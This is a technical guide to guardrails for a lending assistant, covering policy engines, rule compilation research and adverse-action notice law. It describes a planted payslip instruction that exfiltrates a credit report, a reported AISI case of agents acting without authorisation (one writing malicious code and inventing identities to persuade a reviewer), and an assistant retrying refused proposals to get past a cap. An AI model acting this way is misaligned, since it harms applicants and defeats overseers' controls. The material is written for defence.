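The disposition engine can deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe an action. Three of these outcomes match the decisions in the Rego example. Fintech News Singapore explains that "observe" lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring. The lender might use it for a reminder to an applicant who changed address yesterday. It would be a poor choice for releasing money, because flagging a payment does not reverse it.

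Boksic lists five factors that calibrate the outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of the impact on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Most of them resemble the OCC's factors, but the OCC does not list novelty. A rule about novelty needs a record of normal behaviour. If the assistant usually makes 30 proposals a day and makes 300 on Tuesday, the engine needs the earlier daily counts to detect the increase and escalate all 300.

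Generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, produce a definite result, while AI-specific controls, such as a check on the quality of the agent's evidence, are often probabilistic. A lender that uses both should enforce its 40% cap and its authority limits with controls that produce a definite result.

The envelope has a weakness, which Boksic says the white paper itself points out. The agent declares its own trace of the tools it called and the data it retrieved, so a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but internally consistent trace. This is a strong reason for the gateway to fetch its own facts. It also matters when choosing between the two ways of installing SAFR that Fintech News Singapore describes. In a native integration, the agent writes the envelope before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the calls that existing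 agents make. It intercepts a call whether or not the agent declares it, though it may not have the agent's reason. The gateway is probably also the only practical option for a lender that buys its assistant from a vendor.

The white paper's case studies cover three areas. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments. In client engagement, they draft material within approved limits. The examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. None of the areas is consumer lending, although the paper names credit assessment as an application. Neither Rajah & Tann Asia nor Fintech News Singapore reports error rates or losses from the trials, so the case studies are better evidence that large firms find the design workable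 than that it prevents bad transactions.

SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance and neither expresses supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* (2026) nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it. This is a law firm's prediction, based on how earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore shaped the authority's discussions with firms. The same commentary says the checkpoint replaces a human approver, which overstates the change because "escalate" sends the action to a person.

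The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that in November 2026 the authority's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol for agents that act for customers. The protocol would let a financial firm establish an outside agent's identity, authority and mandate. A lender may need a similar check once applicants use their own assistants to apply for loans.

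### Rules over the history of a session

The Rego rules check one call at a time, so they can miss a harmful action that looks harmless on its own. Suppose the lender later gives the assistant a general email tool, and a payslip contains a hidden instruction to send the applicant's credit report to an outside address. The assistant has permission to read both documents and to send email, and a check of the email call alone would cover only the recipient and text.

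Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE to catch such sequences. FORGE keeps a graph of events, which include messages, tool calls and their results, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks the graph against rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A version for the lender might look like this:

```
FromUpload(e)  :- Upload(e).
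FromUpload(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), FromUpload(d).
FromReport(e)  :- CreditReport(e).
FromReport(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), FromReport(d).
Deny(a)        :- OutsideEmail(a), FromUpload(a), FromReport(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event counts as coming from an upload if it is an upload or depends on another event that comes from one. Because the second line refers to itself, it follows a chain of any length, such as from the email to a summary and from the summary to the payslip. The next pair does the same for credit reports. The last line blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an upload and a credit report. As in the Rego example, a denial overrides a permission, and the firm chooses what happens when neither applies.

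Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, and the same facts always give the same answer. Both properties matter for a check that runs before every action. Rego borrows much from Datalog but does not allow rules that refer to themselves. A lender that uses Rego can instead follow chains of linked events with a built-in graph function, provided the gateway records the events and passes them in.

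These rules can also block legitimate actions. FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it links an action to everything the assistant saw beforehand, whether or not the assistant used it. The rules could block an email about branch opening hours because the assistant had opened a payslip and a credit report earlier in the session. The problem is worse in lending, because almost everything in a loan file depends on documents the applicant uploaded. A rule against all actions that trace back to an upload would stop every loan proposal, so the lender has to block particular combinations instead, as the last line does.

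A single call also doesn't reveal that a loan has been split. If the gateway considers two $15,000 proposals separately, each shows a ratio of 35.7%. Session history would expose the split only if both proposals came from the same session, and the assistant might make one for the first officer on Monday and the other for a different officer on Tuesday. The loan system is a better place to look because it holds every request from the applicant. When the facts include pending loans, the first $15,000 proposal goes to the second officer, and the other brings the ratio to 42.3%, so the engine denies it.

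This works only if the gateway handles one request per applicant at a time. If two requests for the same applicant arrive in the same second, the gateway could collect the facts for each before recording either, and both would pass.

The lender therefore doesn't need an event graph for every rule that depends on past events. When the relevant history is a number or date in an official record, such as total borrowing or the number of reminders sent, the gateway can supply it as an ordinary fact. The lender does need the graph to trace where the content of a message came from.

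### When the engine does not answer

If a policy engine crashes or loses its network connection, a lender's gateway should refuse requests rather than let them through. An hour without reminders does little harm, but a single unchecked loan may take months to recover. The lender should set a time limit, such as half a second, after which the gateway refuses any request if the engine hasn't responded.

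The message to staff has to distinguish that refusal from a real "deny", a distinction Handschuh and colleagues insist on. If an outage looks like a decision, the first officer may tell the applicant that the loan broke a rule when no rule ran. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a failure as approval. Among systems entered in an October 2026 hackathon or used as comparisons for it, Handschuh and colleagues found one that recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes" and another that recorded an unreadable reply as "clean".

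They include this principle in a wider pattern for combining checks, the "Fail-Safe Union". The firm ranks the possible outcomes by strictness and applies the strictest one that any check returns. If a check returns no usable result, the firm treats it as a cautious one. The lender could add a language model that reads the applicant's letters for signs of fraud, which the Rego rules cannot do. The proposal would wait for an officer if the model flagged a letter as suspicious, and would still be subject to the 40% cap if it flagged nothing.

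Each added check also produces false alarms. Three independent checks that each wrongly hold 2% of proposals would together wrongly hold almost 6%, or about 35 of the lender's 600 applications a month. Handschuh and colleagues advise against using this pattern when the stricter outcome is harmful, and a wrongful refusal harms an applicant. The fraud check should therefore be able to hold a loan for a person to review, but not refuse it.

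Running a copy of the engine on the same machine as the gateway reduces outages and response time. Comparing a ratio with a cap takes almost no time, so most of the delay comes from fetching facts. If each check took 200 milliseconds and an application involved 40 tool calls, the checks would add eight seconds, which hardly matters when an officer spends ten minutes on the file. The delay would matter more to a firm whose agents trade or make payments continuously. SAFR's audit log records the time spent at each stage, which helps identify the slowest one.

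Local copies can go out of date. If the lender lowers its cap to 38% and one copy misses the change, that copy will still pass a $22,500 loan at 39.0%. The lender can use the version number in the log to find every loan the old rules allowed.

### Closing every other route

The gateway protects the loan system only from requests that pass through it. The lender should list everything else that can write to the loan records, which may include the screens officers use, an overnight job that imports files, a database administrator's password and a vendor's support account. Neither the assistant nor the host application that runs it should be able to reach any of these. In practice, the loan system accepts the assistant's calls only if they come from the gateway's network address and use the gateway's own key, which the assistant cannot access.

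Forgotten interfaces are a common gap. An old version of the booking interface that nobody has switched off would let a caller bypass the gateway. Boksic reports that 17% of the API endpoints in Treblle's data were live and reachable but received no legitimate traffic, though the figure comes from one vendor's customers and may not describe banks.

An agent may look for such a route to the loan system even when nobody tells it to. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. A second officer who approves proposals is also a route to the loan system, and closing the technical routes makes security depend more on that officer's judgement.

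The policy rules need the same protection as the records. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantees do not cover any policy that lets an agent change the policy itself. The assistant's host application should have no write access to the rule files or the gateway's settings.

### What the assistant learns from a refusal

After a denial, the gateway should tell the assistant which rule blocked the action and what next step is permitted. For example, it could report that the ratio exceeds the cap and that the first officer may file an exception request. Without this explanation, the assistant may guess or try to get around the rule.

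Specific messages help models correct their mistakes. When Handschuh and colleagues had a model repair rejected drafts of rules, naming the fix raised successful first repairs from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10. They also cite work by Kambhampati and others in which feedback from a reliable checker raised the share of executable plans from about 12% to 82% in one planning domain. In both cases, the model was supposed to keep trying until its output passed the check.

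A lender does not always want the assistant to revise a refused proposal until it passes. If the policy engine refuses a $30,000 loan over 60 months because the ratio is too high, the assistant might propose the same amount over 84 months. That lowers the monthly payment to about $530 and the ratio to 39.6%, which is within the cap, but the applicant would pay about $4,400 more in interest. An officer might reasonably offer the longer term as a choice for the applicant, rather than as a workaround the assistant found by trial and error. The lender can limit the assistant to two refused proposals per case, after which the file returns to the first officer. It can also attach earlier refusals to any later proposal, so the senior officer who receives the 84-month version sees that the 60-month version was refused.

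How much detail the engine should give about a refusal also depends on who can see it. The officers' assistant can receive the exact cap and ratio, because officers already know the policy. The chat window for applicants should not show the engine's reasons, because a fraudster could keep reapplying with different invented incomes until the refusals stop.

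## Turning written credit policy into machine-checked rules

The fictional lender's Rego rules came from sentences that already contained numbers, namely the 40% cap and the $25,000 authority limit. Most of a real credit policy is harder to translate. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes the corporate lending policy that Erste Bank uses in Austria, which has 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes and refers to 38 other documents. A cover sheet changes a few paragraphs for Austria, and one annex sets thresholds for each country.

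An exact limit in a credit policy depends on terms the policy may not define, such as "income". Standards such as "satisfactory repayment history" are often left vague so that an officer can decide, but a program cannot check them without a more specific test. Exceptions can appear pages away from the rule they modify. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a way to turn policy text into rules with a language model, reports that single sentences produced incomplete rules when a clause relied on the surrounding text, and that whole paragraphs worked best.

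Documents can also conflict. Suppose the lender's credit policy caps the debt-to-income ratio at 40%, while its car-loan guide allows 43%. A policy engine applies whichever limit someone entered, whereas an officer who noticed the conflict would ask a manager.

### Sorting the clauses

Before anyone writes code, the lender should decide which clauses a rule can settle, which need a person's judgement, and which need rewriting. The table shows these decisions for six clauses from the fictional lender's documents.

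| Clause | Treatment | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| "The debt-to-income ratio must not exceed 40%." | Rule | The ratio against the cap |
| "Total borrowing above $25,000 requires a senior officer." | Rule | All the applicant's loans, including pending requests |
| "The applicant must have a satisfactory repayment history." | Recorded judgement | That an officer answered yes and gave a reason |
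| "A senior officer may approve an exception where other strengths offset the risk." | Recorded judgement | That a senior officer entered the exception under their own login |
| "Officers should normally obtain recent payslips." | Rewrite as "two payslips, the later one no more than 45 days old" | The number of payslips and their dates |
| "Car loans may go up to 43%." | Rewrite to state which document prevails | Nothing until the lender resolves the conflict |

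Replacing "satisfactory repayment history" with a number, such as no payment more than 30 days late in the past 12 months, would make decisions more consistent but would also change the policy. An applicant who missed a payment while in hospital would fail, and one who defaulted 13 months ago would pass. The owner of the credit policy, not the programmer, should decide whether to make this change. Alternatively, the lender could have the rule clear only applicants with no late payments at all and refer the others to an officer.

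Many clauses produce no rule about the application. At Erste Bank, a language model found 34 to 36 usable rules in the 90 paragraphs each time Voboril ran it. Some of the other paragraphs defined terms or described internal procedures.

Some requirements depend on what a customer said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorted the 43 requirements in a test airline's policy by the information needed to check them. Only 14 could be checked from the requested action. Another 10 also needed a look-up in the airline's records, which a gateway like the lender's could supply, and 19 depended on the conversation, for example on whether the customer had agreed to a booking. A lender faces the same problem with an applicant's consent to a credit report. It should record consent through a button or signed form, so that a rule can check a field instead of the conversation.

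### One clause becomes a rule

The clause "The debt-to-income ratio must not exceed 40%" does not specify which income or which debts to count. If the applicant earns $5,000 before tax and takes home $4,100, the ratio on the $18,000 loan is 37.0% using income before tax and 45.1% using take-home pay. The fictional lender uses income before tax, counts the contractual payment on each loan and the minimum payment on each credit card, and excludes rent.

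Income and existing debts come from the figures that the first officer confirmed in the loan system, and the affordability calculator supplies the new payment. A blank debt figure must not count as zero, because the $30,000 loan would then show a ratio of 13.3% and pass easily. The calculator therefore returns no ratio if any figure is blank, the engine denies the proposal, and the gateway shows the first officer which figure is missing.

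Total payments of $2,002 give a ratio of 40.04%, which a screen might display as 40.0%. The engine compares the unrounded ratio with the cap and denies the loan. The screen should show two decimal places, or officers will think the engine has refused a loan that meets the policy. A ratio of exactly 40% passes because the clause's wording is "must not exceed", but it would fail if the wording were "must be below".

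A senior officer can still lift the cap for a single loan by recording an exception. Each exception expires after 30 days because the applicant's finances may change.

The tests record these choices in a form a program can check. With an income of $5,000, total payments of $1,995, $2,000 and $2,005 give ratios of 39.9%, 40.0% and 40.1%.

```
package lender.assistant_test

import data.lender.assistant

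proposal(ratio) := {
    "action": "propose_loan",
    "facts": {
        "figures_confirmed": true,
        "ratio": ratio,
        "total_borrowing": 18000
    }
}

test_below_cap if {
    assistant.decision == "escalate" with input as proposal(0.399)
}

test_at_cap if {
    assistant.decision == "escalate" with input as proposal(0.400)
}

test_above_cap if {
    assistant.decision == "deny" with input as proposal(0.401)
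}

test_no_ratio if {
    assistant.decision == "deny" with input as proposal(null)
}
```

Each test pairs an invented proposal with the decision the engine should return. A fifth test should confirm that a ratio of 42.3% with an approved exception produces "escalate".

The lender needs tests for both outcomes, because a rule set that denied everything would pass every test that expects a refusal. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) applies a similar standard to Rego written by a language model. A policy counts as correct only if it compiles and passes an automatic style check, positive tests and negative tests.

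All the tests above start from a finished ratio, so they would pass even if the calculator divided by take-home pay. The calculator needs its own tests that start from dollar amounts. For example, given existing payments of $1,450 and a new payment of $550, it should return exactly 0.4.

### Compiling rules from the policy text

Writing these rules by hand is practical for a few dozen clauses. For a longer policy, a lender might ask a language model to write the first draft. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a system that drafts rules this way and then checks them with ordinary software.

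NOMOS first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. A person prepares that list and the code that evaluates the conditions, so somebody at a lender would still have to define the debt-to-income ratio. The model makes five attempts. A program compares each candidate with the list of available tools, repairs or rejects defective ones, and keeps those that most attempts produced. The finished rules run without a language model.

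The checks were necessary. Yu and colleagues used a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. In one case, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The equivalent at the fictional lender would be a rule that blocks every action, including confirming the figures, until an officer has confirmed them. In a separate run with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function.

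With the checks on, the system kept ten airline rules and five shop rules. The share of the agent's changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, as measured by a separate set of hand-written rules. The agent made a third as many changes but completed slightly more tasks. At the shop, where the number of changes stayed about the same, the share that broke policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. More than half of the remaining shop violations involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

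A missing rule is hard to notice, and default deny does not always make up for it. If the lender's compiler skipped the 40% cap, the $30,000 request would still go to an officer under the rule that lets the assistant propose loans.

Yu and colleagues also tried simulated banking tasks with instructions hidden in the documents. The attacker succeeded in 46.5% of 288 attempts without the rules and in none with them. In 8 attempts, however, the agent sent an injected payment to somebody already in the customer's payment history, which the policy allowed. Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and have not released the system's code.

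### Letting a language model judge each request

A lender could instead leave the policy in plain language and have a language model apply it to every request. The model can interpret clauses that no rule covers, but its answers can vary, and the lender pays for a model call each time.

*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) tests a Gemini model that decides whether employees may use company data. The model decided 10 of 14 invented requests correctly. In three of its four errors, it gave conditional approval to requests it should have denied, such as a request for financial data from someone without clearance. Adding fixed rules that override the model corrected all three and raised the total to 13. The study used the same 14 cases for both results, so it doesn't show how the fixed rules would handle new requests.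 It concludes that the system beats manual review and rule-based engines, but it reports no measurements of either.

PolicyGuard, which Yu and colleagues compare with NOMOS, is a judge that reads the whole conversation before each change. Kang and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks from the same airline benchmark. The share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, it was right in every attempt with all three models. Kang and colleagues then added false claims of approval or identity checks, testing only GPT 5.4, and its result fell to between 21 and 23 of the 24 tasks.

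Their results also include ToolGuard, a rival system that turns the policy into code that has no access to the conversation. It helped GPT 5.4 but lowered Claude's score from 72% to 58% because it blocked too many legitimate changes. NOMOS, by contrast, tracks whether the customer has confirmed a change, but nobody has yet compared the two systems under the same conditions.

The first three rows of the table use the same airline tasks and agent, so their success rates are comparable. The last two rows come from different tests.

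| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by hand (Yu and colleagues) | 42.8% of attempts succeeded | Staff time, not measured | Not reported separately |
| Rules compiled by NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | 47.6% of attempts succeeded | 40 model calls per policy version on a local model, with no usage fee | About 3 microseconds per decision |
| Language-model judge (Yu and colleagues' version) | 47.2% of attempts succeeded | 347 model calls in 250 conversations | 37.1 seconds per conversation, against 21.3 with NOMOS |
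| Language-model judge (Kang and colleagues) | 58% to 78% of tasks correct in all four attempts | About 0.7 to 1.6 cents extra per task | Median of 8 to 19 seconds per check, depending on the model |
| Language-model judge (Al Mandalawi and colleagues) | 10 of 14 alone; 13 of 14 with fixed rules | Not reported | Median under one minute |

The airline tests can show whether a method helps an agent finish varied tasks without breaking a policy, but not how often it would misapply a credit policy. With 50 tasks, they could also easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. The 14 data-access cases are even less informative, because a score of 13 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 99%.

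Better tests need an agreed correct answer for each clause. *AutoCedar* (2026), a study of language models that write Cedar policies, notes that existing collections of written requirements lack correct Cedar policies to compare with. The study created 200 test cases by having a language model rewrite formal specifications as ordinary prose. That prose is probably tidier than a bank's real policy.

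Part of the difficulty comes from the policy, not the method. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 159 changes that their hand-written rules had already classified, in a sample chosen to include many violations. The model's verdict differed from the rules' on 77 of them. In 30 of those cases the model made a factual error, such as ruling that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. In another 43, the model's interpretation of the policy differed from the one written into the rules, most often over whether one "yes" from the customer could cover several changes. Clearer policy wording would have settled many of those 43.

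*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives some support to this view. It compared declarative rules, hand-written code and a language model, all supplied with the same facts, and each classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that the methods are equally good, but the result suggests that complete facts and instructions matter at least as much as the method.

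The fictional lender has a short list of limits, so it makes sense to write its rules by hand. A larger lender could compile a first draft automatically and have staff correct it. A language-model judge is better suited to flagging possible problems in a file than to enforcing the cap.

### The Erste Bank prototype

Erste Bank tried a language model in that supporting role. Voboril built the prototype during an internship, using Claude Opus 4.8 and real corporate loan applications. The model first extracts rules from the lending policy and stores each one with its conditions, exceptions and source paragraph. It then checks an application against one rule at a time and returns a verdict with reasons. Because the two steps are separate, an expert can correct the rules before the model applies them.

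Voboril ran the extraction five times. Of the 37 different rules it produced, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This shows that the extraction is stable, but it could still misread the policy in the same way each time.

The main test applied 36 rules to 11 applications, for a total of 396 checks. The model marked 290 checks as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions and 38 as non-compliant. It found information missing in 25 and referred 2 for manual review. The applications contained 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, and the model flagged 11. It missed one after failing to determine whether some loan conditions applied to the new loan or an older one. It identified the other but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception.

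The prototype also found problems that earlier reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral and an incomplete environmental risk assessment. Some of its other warnings were wrong, but Voboril did not count the false alarms because classifying every finding would have taken too much expert time. The prototype gave 106 verdicts other than "compliant" on the 11 applications, almost ten each, and some were about the same problem. Without the number of false alarms, a bank can't tell whether the prototype would save reviewers time.

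Voboril presents it as a way to support reviewers, not replace them. All 11 applications had known exceptions, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat an application without any. The study also gives no figures for cost or delay.

### When a rule is wrong every time

A deterministic rule gives the same answer to the same facts, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose an applicant wants the $30,000 loan partly to pay off debts that cost $600 a month. The ratio after the loan would be 30.3%, but if the calculator still counts the old payments, it returns 42.3% and the engine refuses the loan. It will also refuse other applicants in the same position, even though the rule passes its tests at 39.9%, 40.0% and 40.1%.

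Comparing two rule sets may not reveal such a mistake. The airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights, but a separate clause lets them change cabin. The compiled rule blocked both changes. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contained the same error, so when they compared the two sets, all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals counted as correct under the hand-written rules.

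Replaying old cases can reveal errors that structural checks miss. In the same benchmark, a telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS compiled this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the opposite of what was intended. Yu and colleagues tested the rule on recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded and found that it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

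The lender can run its rules on past loans and have an officer review the cases where the engine's result differs from the original decision. The officer should also review some cases where the two agree, because both may be wrong in the same way.

### Changing a rule

Every rule needs an owner in the credit department, who decides what it means, and an engineer who maintains its code. The lender should store each rule with the policy sentence it implements and that sentence's version, much as NOMOS keeps the original clause with each rule. When the credit committee amends a sentence, the engineer can then find every rule that depends on it.

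The rules, definitions and tests belong in a version-control system, which records each change with its author and reason. Someone who neither requested nor wrote the change should review it. Before looking at the test results, the reviewer should use the policy text to work out the correct result for a few cases, because a programmer who misreads a clause will probably repeat the mistake in the tests. The program that releases new rules should block any change that lacks the reviewer's approval or fails a test.

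If the committee lowers the cap from 40% to 38% and the engineer types 38 instead of 0.38, no applicant's ratio will exceed the cap, and the engine will stop refusing loans on affordability. A test with a ratio of 38.1% would catch this. The lender can also replay the last month's 600 applications under the old and new rules. If the denials disappear, someone has made a mistake. The replay also lets the committee see the effect of its decision, for example that 30 applications would change from "escalate" to "deny".

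Software should repeat its structural checks whenever it loads a rule file, in case somebody has edited the file by hand. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this step removed a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools. But it examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other.

A rule change also needs a start date and a decision about proposals already in the queue. For example, a $22,500 loan with a ratio of 39.0% may have been waiting for the second officer's approval since before the cap fell to 38%. The booking program checks loans against the current rules, so it would reject this one even after the officer approved it. If the committee wants to honour earlier proposals, the rule has to check the date of each proposal.

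Urgent changes can go through a shorter approval process if they only make the rules stricter. An engineer who discovers a missing decimal point in a rule at night should be able to stop all loan proposals without anyone else's approval, but allowing them again should require two people.

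## Keeping explanations of credit decisions accurate

If the fictional lender's rules stop the $30,000 loan, US law entitles the applicant to the lender's specific reasons. A letter that gives the wrong reason can break the law even if the refusal was correct. Denying the assistant access to `book_loan` doesn't prevent this, because it can still draft the letter.

### The notice US law requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B, which contains the duty to notify. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* starts the 30-day limit when the application is complete, meaning the lender has everything it normally considers. If the last payslip arrives on 1 December, the deadline is 31 December.

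A lender that refuses a consumer loan must notify the applicant in writing. If the notice leaves out the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. If the applicant is a company that had revenue above $1 million in its last financial year, the lender need only notify it within a reasonable time and give written reasons on request.

The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it considered. "Internal policy" and "did not reach the qualifying score" are too vague. According to the official comments, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. When an automatic-denial factor such as the 40% cap caused the refusal, the lender must name it. If the lender uses both a score and a separate judgement, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. For example, if the original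 applicant passed the scoring model and failed only the cap, none of the reasons should come from the score.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, one with a checklist of common reasons. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" fits the cap, and "Limited credit experience" is a separate box. The appendix states that a lender does not meet its duty by ticking the nearest box when the real reason isn't listed.

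A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in the refusal to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if recent inquiries are one of them). These factors explain the credit agency's score and may have nothing to do with the refusal. Under the official comments, listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons. An assistant could easily mistake a key factor such as "short credit history" for a reason and copy it into the paragraph on why the lender refused.

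### Withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB once had guidance on how this duty applies to algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them easily. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned lenders against relying on the sample checklist when its reasons did not match their own. It also explained that the notices are meant to help people detect discrimination, improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

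The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute what any of them said, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary. A lender should no longer cite the circulars as current guidance, but their withdrawal gives it little new freedom, because the regulation itself requires accurate, specific reasons and its appendix contains the warning about the nearest box.

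The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes remove liability for neutral policies with unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. These changes leave the notice duty in place, and the CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* still requires reasons that match the factors considered. A lawsuit against the amendments, which Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported was continuing in August, should not affect the notices.

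Colorado will require more of banks starting in January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors. A lender that lets its assistant read three months of bank statements would have a lot of data to show a refused applicant.

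### What an applicant in the EU can ask for

In the US, the official comments on Regulation B let a lender give "length of residence" as a reason for denying credit without adding that the period was too short. An EU lender may owe a fuller explanation, because the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. The Court held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the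 earlier SCHUFA judgment had left the extent of the right to an explanation open.

Under the CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. The judgment suggests telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, as one practical method. Handing over the algorithm is neither necessary nor enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority can examine the material privately and decide how much to disclose.

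The affordability calculator can show what would have brought the ratio for the $30,000 loan down to the cap. With everything else unchanged, either an income of about $5,294 a month or other debt payments about $118 lower would have been enough. The assistant should not tell the applicant "you would have been approved", because a loan above $25,000 also needs a senior officer's approval.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the lender. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that are based on the output of most high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can therefore apply even when an officer made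 the decision, if they based it on the assistant's output.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies to lenders. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposed delay as covering Chapter III of the Act, which contains most of the high-risk duties. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, so on a literal reading it took effect in August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that the right to an explanation does not apply until December 2027. Preparing the explanation is easier than disputing an applicant's right to it.

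### From the recorded reason to the letter

The lender can meet these duties by separating the choice of reasons from the choice of words. When the second officer refuses the $30,000 loan, the loan system takes the reason and figures from the policy engine. Before the assistant drafts anything, the officer confirms that this was the actual reason or records another.

```
{
  "case": "A-1042",
  "decision": "refused",
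  "decided_by": "second-officer",
  "date": "2026-12-10",
  "requested_amount": 30000,
  "reasons": [
    {
      "code": "ratio_over_cap",
      "ratio": 0.42347,
      "cap": 0.40,
      "income": 5000,
      "total_payments": 2117.33
    }
  ],
  "assistant_role": "summarised documents; drafted memo"
}
```

The last field is there for Article 86, since an applicant may ask what the AI system did.

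Next, the host application starts a new session and gives the assistant only this record and a library of approved sentences. It does not give the assistant the bank statements, the credit report or the assistant's own earlier memo. The assistant therefore can't copy a key factor from the credit report, though it might still invent one. Each approved sentence has a label, and the assistant returns a list of labels in a sensible order. An ordinary program then builds the letter and fills in the numbers from the record.

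A checking program compares the draft with the record. If R is the set of principal reasons in the record and E is the set of reasons in the draft, the letter passes only if

E = R

The check has to find any reasons the assistant added (those in E but not in R) and any it left out (those in R but not in E). A letter that gives one true reason but omits another is also inaccurate.

If the sets differ, the correspondence system withholds the letter and the case goes to an officer. The 30-day deadline still applies, so the lender needs a fallback, such as a plain letter that the loan system builds directly from the record a week before the deadline. The second officer approves the letter in either case.

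Many lenders may be better off using the fallback from the start. If nearly every refusal rests on one of a few reasons, a program that fills in a standard form is enough, and no language model is needed. The assistant is more useful for follow-up questions, such as whether rent counts as debt, but it may need to answer these in its own words, which are harder to check. A program can confirm that every number in the answer appears in the record, and a second language model can look for extra reasons. The program would miss an extra reason such as "you have only recently started borrowing", which contains no number, and the second model might miss it too because it doesn't mention credit history. When the check is uncertain, the lender should withhold the answer.

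### An accurate letter and a fluent one

The main paragraph of an accurate letter could read:

> We cannot approve your request for $30,000. The reason is excessive obligations in relation to income. With this loan, your monthly debt payments would be $2,117, or 42.3% of your $5,000 monthly income before tax. Our limit is 40%.

An assistant that had the whole file and a request for a friendly letter might write this instead:

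> After a careful review, we found that your debts are a little high and your credit history is still quite short. Keeping a credit card open and paying it on time for a year would put you in a stronger position.

The second letter gives the wrong reason for the refusal, a short credit history, though it reads better and most people would find it believable. Following its advice for a year could also leave the applicant further from approval, because a new card with a minimum payment of $35 a month would worsen the real problem by raising the ratio on the $30,000 loan to 43.0%.

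Under the check, the assistant could produce that paragraph only by using an approved sentence about short credit history. That sentence's label would not match any reason in the record, so the letter would not go out.

### Offering $18,000 instead

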